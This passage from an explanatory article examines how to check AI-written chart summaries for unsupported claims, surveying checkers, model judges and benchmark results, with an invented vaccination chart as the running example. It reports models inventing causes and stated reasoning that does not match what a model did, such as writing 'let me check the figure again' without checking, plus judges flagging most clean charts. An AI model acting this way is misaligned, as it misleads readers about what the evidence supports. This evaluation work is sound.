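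Table extraction wasn't the main difficulty. When the researchers replaced DePlot's tables with the originals, the checker's results barely changed. However, the charts were fairly simple, and DePlot had trained on similar ones.

The study doesn't report results for causal claims separately, and its instructions treat missing information inconsistently. One example given to PaLM-2 is a sentence saying that "community garden" can mean different things. The answer supplied with it is that "the claim is false", because the statistics don't mention a definition. Human raters were told to mark general knowledge, such as a definition, as entailed if they knew it was correct. They were also told not to accept sentences that added information about the chart, so many would probably have rejected "Vaccination caused the fall", but a rater who treated it as general knowledge could have accepted it.

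The paper's main illustration includes a causal sentence that passed the check. The chart shows changes in the revenue and fixed costs of Polish companies in 2020, and the sentence says that the coronavirus pandemic "had a significant impact" on revenues. The percentages alone couldn't establish this, but the sentence is faithful to the chart's title, which begins "Impact of the coronavirus pandemic". A more useful checker would report whether the title or the numbers supported the claim, so that a reader could see that the cause came from whoever wrote the title.

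### Removing unsupported sentences

ChaTS-Pi uses these scores to produce better summaries. It generates ten candidates, removes the sentences that fail from each, and returns the candidate with the highest share of sentences that passed.

| Method | Remaining sentences rejected by raters |
|---|---|
| PaLM-2 summary, unchanged | 24.5% |
| Failed sentences removed | 14.8% |
| Best of ten candidates chosen | 10.6% |
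| Best candidate chosen and failed sentences removed | 7.3% |

Choosing among several candidate summaries helped more than deleting sentences from a single one. If some of a model's summaries credit vaccination for a fall and others only describe the fall, choosing a descriptive one avoids the causal claim without leaving gaps in the text.

With this method, the share of sentences that raters considered relevant fell from 69% to 57%. Krichene and colleagues explain that relevant sentences often contain several statistics, while the checker tends to favour simpler sentences.

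Like the filter that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used on training captions, ChaTS-Pi can delete correct values along with an unsupported cause. Suppose the invented summary reads: "Vaccination caused the rate to fall from 12.0 to 3.0, a drop of 75%. It fell faster in the first ten weeks. Immunity will keep the rate low." If the checker flags both unsupported claims, F(S) is 1/3 and only the middle sentence remains. The reader would not learn how far the rate fell or what "it" refers to. A checker that judged each claim separately could delete the unsupported claims and keep "The rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0, a drop of 75%."

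### What a matching number proves

A simpler check looks only at numbers. Eliza and Rahman included one in their July 2026 study, *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, in which models labelled the sources of their own claims. For 76 of the 102 charts, they had machine-readable data to compare with. A program extracted every number from the claims that the models had labelled DIRECT and compared it with the available values. A number y matched a value x if

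|y − x| ≤ max(0.5, 0.02|x|).

The margin is 2% of the true value or 0.5, whichever is larger. Of 4,210 numbers, 3,264 (77.5%) matched within this margin. The match rate was 79.7% for Gemini, 79.0% for GPT and 71.3% for Llama.

The fixed margin of 0.5 applies to values up to 25, above which the 2% margin is larger. It is generous for small values. At week 20 of the invented chart, the true rate is 3.0, so a summary that gave it as 3.4 would pass. This 13% error would change the calculated fall from 75% to 72%. For a true value of 0.4, the rule would even accept 0. A fixed margin makes more sense for percentages between 0 and 100 than for rates like these, so a checker should set its margin according to the chart's scale.

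The rule can also reject correct numbers. The 75% drop is correct and could be labeled DIRECT, but the rule would reject it because 75 doesn't appear in the invented table. Some of the 22.5% that didn't match may therefore have been correct calculations, so that figure isn't an error rate.

A matching number doesn't show that a sentence is right either. Eliza and Rahman stress that a match doesn't verify the category, relationship or interpretation attached to the number. "The rate at week 5 was 6.0" uses a number from the table but puts it in the wrong week. "Vaccination brought the rate down to 3.0" would pass because 3.0 is correct. "Vaccination caused the fall" contains no number, so the audit would skip it.

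A number in a summary can also match the chart but not the source table. One chart in the study plotted penguins' flipper length against body mass. GPT and Gemini each reported 342 penguins in at least one condition: 151 Adelie, 68 Chinstrap and 123 Gentoo. The source table had 344 rows, with one more Adelie and one more Gentoo. Two rows lacked a measurement needed to plot them, so the chart had 342 points and the models' count was correct.

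A checker that compared the count exactly with the number of rows would have marked the count as contradicted. The 2% margin would have hidden the difference, since it allows an error of almost 7 on a count of 344. The table and the chart describe slightly different sets of penguins, and neither result identifies this. The checker needs the data as plotted, after any filtering or averaging, and a record of what changed.

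### When the table has to come from the image

Many charts have no accessible table, so the checker's results depend on how well a model can extract one. Scores on ChartQA, the usual test, make extraction look easier than it is. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* points out that ChartQA's charts often have few data points and show the values as text, so a model can copy them without using the axes.

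Charts of epidemics are much harder. Berkane and Majumder (2026), in *EpiCurveBench*, collected 1,000 real ones covering 14 diseases, 37 countries and the years 1849 to 2025. Half had at least 156 data points, and the largest had 8,592. The researchers asked models to extract the values and scored them with a measure that lines up the extracted series with the true one, even if some points are missing or shifted in time. For one series,

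score = 1 − C / (matches + gaps).

C is the total penalty. Each missing or extra point adds 1. Each matched point adds its error divided by the range of the vertical axis, or 1 if the error is more than 1% of that range.

Suppose a model read the invented chart, with an axis from 0 to 12, as 12.0, 9.0, 6.1, 4.2 and 3.4. The 6.1 is off by 0.1, which is 0.8% of the range, and adds 0.008 to the total error. The 3.4 is off by 0.4, or 3.3% of the range, so it counts as completely wrong and adds 1, even though it passed the numeric audit. The score is 1 − 1.008/5 ≈ 80%.

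The table gives each model's best score across the settings tested.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 29.5% |
| TinyChart (specialised) | 11.4% |
| OneChart (specialised) | 9.4% |

When two people extracted the same chart, their results agreed at 90.9% on this measure. Part of the gap comes from the strict 1% limit. Gemini's score rose to 70.6% with a 5% limit, so many of its errors were small. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) describes a model whose average error was 4.87% on an adjusted percentage measure, and still recommends that a person correct the model's tables.

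Berkane and Majumder found that wrong values and missing points caused most of the loss. If the extracted table gives 3.4 for week 20, the checker may reject the correct claim that the rate fell to 3.0. If week 20 is missing, the checker may mark the same claim "not found", as if the model had invented it. A developer therefore has to make sure the table is complete before counting every "not found" claim as unsupported.

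An extracted table can also leave out text printed on the chart. In one example from Krichene and colleagues, DePlot did not extract the subtext of a Portuguese chart, and the resulting summary was too generic. If a chart had a vertical line marked "Vaccination begins", a table with only weeks and rates would omit it. A checker using that table would wrongly return "not found" for a claim about when vaccination began.

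Better extraction wouldn't change the result for the causal claim in the invented summary. As *SciChartAlign* (2026) explains, extraction aims to recover the visible structure and values, not measurements that are absent from the image. Even a perfect table of the invented chart would contain only five weeks and five rates, so "Vaccination caused the fall" would still be "not found".

### Linking claims to parts of the chart

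A checker can look for the parts of the image that support a claim instead of recovering a table. *ChartLens* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this after another model has written its answer. The system finds the bars, pie slices or lines in the image, cuts each line into short segments, and puts a labelled mark on each piece. It then gives the marked chart and the answer to GPT-4o, which checks the answer against the chart and names the marks that support it.

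For claim (a) in the invented summary, the system should mark the beginning and end of the line. For claim (c), it should also mark week 10. For claim (d), it should mark nothing, because no part of the line represents vaccination or what would have happened without it. These marks would let a sighted reader easily see the difference between a trend and its supposed cause.

Suri and colleagues tested ChartLens on more than 1,200 questions. Its F1 scores, which account for both wrong marks selected and correct marks missed, were 35 to 69 out of 100 for bar charts, depending on the dataset, and 49 for pie charts. For line charts, the regions it selected contained 52% to 78% of the supporting points. ChartLens was far more precise than GPT-4o drawing its own boxes, but it still missed much of the evidence.

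The test pairs answers with the chart elements that support them, so it doesn't show how often ChartLens would correctly select nothing when no element supports an answer. A checker needs to be able to do this for causal claims. Given "Vaccination caused the rate to fall from 12.0 to 3.0", the system might mark both ends of the line. Those marks would support the claim that the rate fell, but a reader could take them as evidence for the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into separate claims about the fall and its cause before checking it would make this less likely.

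ChartLens also doesn't cover titles, labels or captions. If a chart's title or a printed note gave a cause, the system would have no mark for that text.

### Data that do support a causal statement

"Not found" isn't the right result for every causal claim. Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiNarrate*, generated summaries from data that include the comparison missing from the invented chart. The data came from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines projections by several research teams. One round had five scenarios for the 2025–26 season:

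| Scenario | Who is vaccinated | Start of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | – |
| B | People at high risk | Mid-August |
| C | People at high risk | Late June |
| D | Everyone eligible | Mid-August |
| E | Everyone eligible | Late June |

The difference between B and C shows the projected effect of starting earlier, because only the date changes. The difference between B and D shows the projected effect of vaccinating more people. Comparing B with E would mix the two effects. EpiNarrate's rules allow a comparison only if the scenarios match in every respect except the one of interest, or if the comparison averages over scenarios in a balanced way. The system may combine B and C to compare vaccinating people at high risk with vaccinating nobody. The rules forbid combining scenarios that target different populations for this purpose, which Datta and colleagues say would make "causal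 attribution impossible". An excerpt from the system's output nonetheless compares A with B and D together, so the system doesn't seem to have applied this rule fully.

The system calculates the differences before a language model writes the summary. For each point, the model must list the comparisons it used, copy their values, show any arithmetic, and confirm that every number appears in those steps. One example subtracts 130,196 from 208,683 to give 78,487 hospitalisations averted. A checker could trace these steps back to the data.

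Across three rounds of projections, a verifier model confirmed 100%, 89% and 100% of the numerical claims in EpiNarrate's summaries. GPT-5.5, given a sample of the data and a direct prompt, scored almost the same, at 100%, 88% and 100%. EpiNarrate had a larger advantage in covering the findings in the experts' own reports, scoring 0.78, 0.44 and 0.62 against 0.35, 0.40 and 0.28 for GPT-5.5. Datta and colleagues caution that the verifier can make mistakes.

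They also show that a summary can make a wrong claim from correct numbers. One generated summary reported that a wider vaccination strategy reduced deaths by 6.6% to 8.4%. Both figures were in the source, but the range left out a third value, a 0.4% rise in deaths.

The invented chart would support a causal statement if it had similar projections. Suppose it showed two lines that both began at 12.0 and rested on the same assumptions except about vaccination, with the vaccination line ending at 3.0 and the other at 8.0. A checker could subtract 3.0 from 8.0 and mark this claim as supported: "In these projections, vaccination lowers the rate at week 20 by 5.0 deaths per 100,000."

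The words "in these projections" are essential. The modellers assume how well the vaccine works and how many people receive it, and the 5.0 follows from those assumptions. If they had assumed that the vaccine had no effect, the two lines would be the same. A claim that vaccination caused a fall in real deaths would still need evidence that the assumptions were right.

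## Using a second model to check the claims

A model judge is a model that checks whether another model's claims are supported. It can work from the chart image, so it doesn't need a data table, and it can use text that table extraction may miss, such as a line marked "Vaccination begins". It is also much faster than human raters. But it was probably trained on much the same articles as the model that wrote the summary, so it may also accept an unsupported claim such as "Vaccination caused the fall".

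### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives the chart, the text to check and instructions. For the invented chart, the instructions might be: "Using only this chart, label each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim can be true and still be unsupported. For each label, name the part of the chart you used." A good judge would label claims (a) to (c) supported, citing values on the line, and would label (d) and (e) unsupported without citing any part of the chart.

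If a developer instead asks the second model for a single yes or no on whether the summary is accurate, the model may answer from general knowledge rather than the chart. A "yes" also wouldn't show whether the model missed the causal claim or accepted it.

The judge model generates its verdict the same way it generates any other text, so the verdict depends both on the chart and on what it learned in training about vaccines and death rates.

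### ChartVE

Along with collecting human ratings of caption errors, Huang and colleagues built ChartVE, an early model for checking sentences against charts. It takes a chart image and a fixed question about whether the image entails a given sentence, and returns a score for that sentence.

The researchers trained the checking model on sentences from human captions as examples of entailment. To create examples of non-entailment, they swapped values, reversed trends and borrowed captions from other charts. For the invented chart, such examples might be "The rate fell from 12.0 to 9.0", "The rate rose" and "Coffee exports doubled".

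None of these examples would teach a model to reject a plausible cause. A swapped value or a reversed trend contradicts the chart, and a caption borrowed from another chart usually has the wrong subject. "Vaccination caused the fall" has the right subject and direction, so it more closely resembles the entailment examples, some of which included outside context.

To compare ChartVE with the human labels, Huang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures whether two sets of scores put items in the same order. Without ties, it is

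τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that both sets put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no overall relationship. The researchers report that ChartVE outperformed the vision-language models of the time at judging whether captions were factual. Those models dated from 2023 or earlier, so this is a low bar today. The human labels also combined every kind of factual error, so a judge could match them fairly well by catching wrong numbers and still accept invented causes.

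### Checking whole descriptions or separate claims

For their ChartFI benchmark, Wang, Shao and colleagues compared four ways of checking chart descriptions. They used either a vision-language model that looked at the image or code that a language model wrote to run on data extracted from the image. They tried each method on the original description and on separate claims taken from it.

The test used 16 descriptions with 938 points to verify, or about 59 per description. Two of the researchers labelled the points by looking at the charts. They scored each method with

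F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where precision, P, is the share of flagged points that were real errors, and recall, R, is the share of real errors that the method flagged. The judge that saw the image and the whole description did best, with an F1 of 0.91. Its recall was 0.88, which implies a precision of about 0.94. Code that checked separate claims had a recall of only 0.73.

Splitting the descriptions also rewrote them, which lost information. The system turned each statement about statistics or trends into a record with six fields, which described each trend only by its direction, such as INCREASE or DECREASE. "Significantly increase" could become "increases", so the checker never received the word that made the claim wrong. If a summary of the invented chart said that the rate "fell only slightly", the record would contain DECREASE and the claim would pass, although the rate fell by 75%.

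A cause could be lost in the same way. "Vaccination drove the rate down from 12.0 to 3.0" describes a trend, and none of the six fields is meant for the trend's cause. ChartFI keeps explanations as ordinary sentences, but this helps only if the system first recognises that the sentence contains an explanation.

Faulty logic in the code accounted for 20.3% of all mistakes across the four methods. For example, the code confirmed that points formed a cluster after finding a single point in the region. Other mistakes came from wrong values in the extracted tables.

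*Format Matters* found that models check claims better against tables than against charts. ChartFI's results seem to conflict with this, but its checkers had to extract their tables from complex scientific charts, while the models in *Format Matters* received theirs directly. ChartFI's result is therefore not a reason for a developer who has the original data to discard it.

The result doesn't rule out giving a separate verdict on each claim. A judge could see the full summary for context and judge each claim in its original wording. Wang, Shao and colleagues didn't test this. Their test was also small, since one chart that a model misread could affect dozens of the 938 points.

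### What a faithfulness score counts

Wang, Shao and colleagues adopted the best method, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and calculated

Faithfulness = 1 − (number of erroneous claims / total number of claims).

| Model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.947 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 |
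| Llama 4 Scout | 0.735 |

These scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with experts' ratings on 80 descriptions. The average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.86, though on only 12 descriptions.

The invented summary has five claims, of which two are unsupported and none are contradicted. The formula gives it a score of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 if unsupported claims count as errors, and 1 − 0/5 = 1.0 if only contradicted claims do.

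ChartFI's definition doesn't settle which is right. It counts "erroneous" claims and has no separate category for claims that a chart neither supports nor contradicts. The typical errors the researchers describe are confused colours, misread values and the wrong trends that result, all of which a chart would contradict. They discuss inaccurate explanations mainly under Acuity, their separate score for interpretation, which gives credit for plausible causes. This suggests that a plausible cause would usually leave the faithfulness score at 1.0, but the judge could reasonably treat it as an error.

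In a long description, the choice would barely affect the score. Two unsupported causes among 59 claims would lower it only from 1.0 to 0.97. GPT-5.4's score of 0.950 is therefore good evidence that it reads charts accurately, but it doesn't show how often its descriptions include unsupported causes. Measuring that requires counting causal claims separately.

### How often models detect causal errors

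In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues tested judges on causal errors as a separate category. Their benchmark has 3,015 chart-caption pairs. Only the caption misleads in 793 pairs, only the chart's design in 1,110, and both in 501. Neither misleads in the other 611, which come from a Reddit forum for well-made charts. Many of the misleading pairs come from the COVID-19 Twitter posts that Lisnic and colleagues classified.

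Eight models received each chart and caption with definitions of seven reasoning errors, such as cherry-picking and causal inference. They had to list the errors that applied, or answer "None", and explain why. A separate request covered seven design errors, such as a truncated axis. The benchmark labels the caption "The positive impact of the UK's vaccination efforts in one graph" as a causal error, and this caption is very close to the invented example.

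The first two columns of the table are F1 scores, and the design score is a weighted average over all seven design errors. The "Causal errors found" column is recall. The last two columns show how often models wrongly flagged clean pairs, first for a causal error and then for any error.

| Model | Causal F1 | Design F1 | Causal errors found | Clean pairs: causal flag | Clean pairs: any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
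| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.63 | 73% | 4% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 85% | 8% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.62 | 91% | 12% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 72% | 11% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.59 | 0.58 | 90% | 17% | 96% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 90% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 12% | 1% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chart version | 0.17 | 0.26 | 10% | 1% | 38% |

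All eight models detected reasoning errors less well than design errors overall. But the six stronger models detected causal inference better than any other reasoning error, and scored at least as high on it as their average for design errors. Some design errors were still easier for them to detect, such as charts with two vertical axes, where they scored 0.81 to 0.92.

The high recall is encouraging, but the models may have achieved it by recognising causal language. Lalai and colleagues suggest that explicit cause-and-effect wording makes these errors easy to spot without much analysis of the data. A judge that flagged every caption containing "because" or "impact" could find many of these errors, but it would also reject causal statements that the chart supports. The reported results don't show how the models treated such statements.

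False alarms matter most when unsupported causes are rare. Suppose GPT-5's rates held for 1,000 chart summaries, and 100 of them named an unsupported cause. GPT-5 would catch 85 of those and wrongly flag 72 of the other 900, so 54% of its flags would be right. If only 20 summaries did, it would catch 17 and wrongly flag about 78, so only 18% of its flags would be right.

The prompt may have encouraged false alarms, because it described the errors as ways people "use captions to spread misinformation". Lalai and colleagues got similar results when they tried more neutral wording with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they kept the remark about misinformation. Model summaries also read differently from tweets, so a calm sentence about vaccination at the end of an accurate description may be harder to catch than a slogan.

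### Broad questions and fluent reasons

Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, asked 16 models a broader question about 2,336 tweets from the same Twitter collection, half of which were misleading. They told the models that each chart might or might not be misleading and asked them to decide, without listing errors to look for.

Most models called far too many charts misleading. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of them. GPT-5.4, the best in the main comparison, caught 86.3% of the misleading tweets, but only 56.4% of its flags were right, which means that it also flagged about two-thirds of the others. The researchers summarised performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. When half the items are misleading, it is

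MCC = (r − f) / √((r + f)(2 − r − f)),

where r is the share of misleading items flagged and f the share of other items flagged. For GPT-5.4, r was 0.863 and f about 0.667, so the coefficient was 0.23. The lowest was 0.04.

The models' explanations were little help in telling correct flags from incorrect ones. When Blasilli and Angelini converted the explanations into vectors, those for misleading and non-misleading tweets overlapped almost completely. The explanations grouped more by the chart's subject than by the kind of error. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence that a flag is correct.

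The study also included 11 visualisation experts, but it doesn't show whether experts detect misleading charts better than models do, because the experts already knew that each chart was misleading and which error it contained. They rated which persuasive techniques and which of the author's motives had contributed. For causal errors, they gave the most weight to the motive of shaping the chart and caption to support a claim. Their ratings varied sharply with the type of error, while most models' ratings varied much less until the researchers told the models what the error was.

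The two studies support asking the judge narrow questions. In Lalai and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 flagged 70% of clean pairs for some error but only 8% for a causal one. To find unsupported causal claims, a judge should therefore identify each causal claim and check the evidence for it, rather than decide whether the summary is misleading.

### Correct answers with unsupported explanations

A judge also has to check any explanation given with a correct answer. Suppose a user asks how far the rate fell on the invented chart, and a model replies, "It fell by 75%, because vaccination protected more people each week." A test that scored only the 75% figure would give this reply full marks without checking the claim about vaccination.

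Dahiya and Saini, in *Beyond Answer Correctness*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured this gap. If R_QA is the set of responses with the correct answer and R_F(E) is the set whose claims are all faithful to the visual evidence, E, the responses that concern them are

H(E) = R_QA \ R_F(E),

meaning those in the first set but not the second. On 200 questions from ChartQA-Pro, a test of chart understanding, 87.1% of a base model's correct responses contained unsupported claims. The researchers then trained the model in two stages, first to be competent with charts and then to be faithful to them. This cut the figure to 35.7%.

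Training evidently can reduce unsupported explanations a great deal, though more than a third of the correct responses still had them. These figures cover unsupported claims of every kind, so they don't show how many were causal. They also count responses rather than claims, and one unsupported claim is enough to put a response in H(E). If every explanation had ten claims, each equally and independently likely to be unsupported, a rate of 18.5% per claim would produce the 87.1%, and 4.3% would produce the 35.7%.

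Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, also found that accuracy and explanation quality could diverge in six models, and that cues in the text shifted explanations more than cues in the image. According to *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, reinforcement learning can raise accuracy while making the stated reasoning less reliable. Adding a reward for faithfulness brought answers and reasoning back into agreement, but combining that reward with deliberately altered training examples risked teaching the model shortcuts. If the reward came from a model judge that accepted familiar causes, training would make the model give those causes more often.

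### Whether a judge accepts familiar causes

The main objection to model judges is that the judge may share the associations that led the first model to suggest a cause. If both models associate "COVID-19 deaths, 2021" with vaccination, the judge's approval adds no evidence for the first model's claim.

Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4V overrated its own corrections of captions, so using the same model as writer and judge is risky. Using a different model as the judge may not be enough. When Wang, Shao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score descriptions for Acuity, the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other, compared with 0.86 and 0.78 with human experts. The models may share preferences that people don't, or the experts' scores may have been less consistent. A judge also has to recognise when information is missing, and many models often failed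 to do this in tests by Wang, Cui and colleagues.

However, the stronger models in Lalai and colleagues' benchmark found 72% to 91% of causal errors, many of them about COVID-19. These models evidently don't accept every familiar explanation when the prompt defines causal errors and asks the model to find them. But the benchmark doesn't separate plausible causes from implausible ones, so a judge could reach those figures by rejecting dubious claims about unproven drugs while still accepting many of the claims about vaccines. No published study appears to have tested whether judges accept familiar causes more often than unfamiliar ones on the same chart.

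### Testing and instructing a judge

A developer could run that test by adapting the label-swap test to keep the chart the same but change the cause in the claim. In the invented results below, two judges evaluate each claim 20 times. The first four claims go with the invented chart. The last goes with a version that has two projected lines, one ending at 3.0 with vaccination and the other at 8.0 without it.

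| Claim | Correct label | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccination caused the fall." | Unsupported | 9 | 0 |
| "New road signs caused the fall." | Unsupported | 0 | 0 |
| "Factor K caused the fall." | Unsupported | 1 | 0 |
| "Vaccination did not cause the fall." | Unsupported | 0 | 0 |
| "In these projections, vaccination lowers the rate at week 20 by 5.0." | Supported | 19 | 2 |

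Judge A accepts vaccination as the cause far more often than it accepts the other causes, though the chart supports none of them, so it is relying on plausibility. Judge B makes no errors on the first four claims, but the last one shows that it rejects almost any causal statement. A test without a supported causal claim would not reveal this.

The instructions can make Judge A's mistake less likely. Besides defining "unsupported" and asking for evidence, they can include the same separate questions that help human raters: whether the chart shows the claim, whether the claim is plausible, and whether its wording is too firm. The judge can then use its general knowledge to answer the question about plausibility.

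A developer could also have the judge list what the chart shows before it sees the summary. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar approach, in which several model agents work through intermediate steps tied to the chart, made models more robust to misleading designs without any warning about deception. The study covered distorted charts rather than invented causes. For the invented chart, the list would contain only five weeks and five rates, so a judge required to check the summary against it would find no support for the claim about vaccination.

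Asking a judge to look again is less reliable, because a model can write "let me check the figure again" without doing so. Shi, Yang and colleagues test for this in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* After a model has reasoned about an image, they swap in a similar image with a different meaning and see whether the model notices. A developer could test a judge the same way by replacing the invented chart with one that rises from 3.0 to 12.0. The judge's verdict on claim (a), that the rate fell from 12.0 to 3.0, should then change from supported to contradicted. Passing this test would show that the judge looked at the line, but the judge could still accept a familiar cause for the rise that the chart doesn't support.
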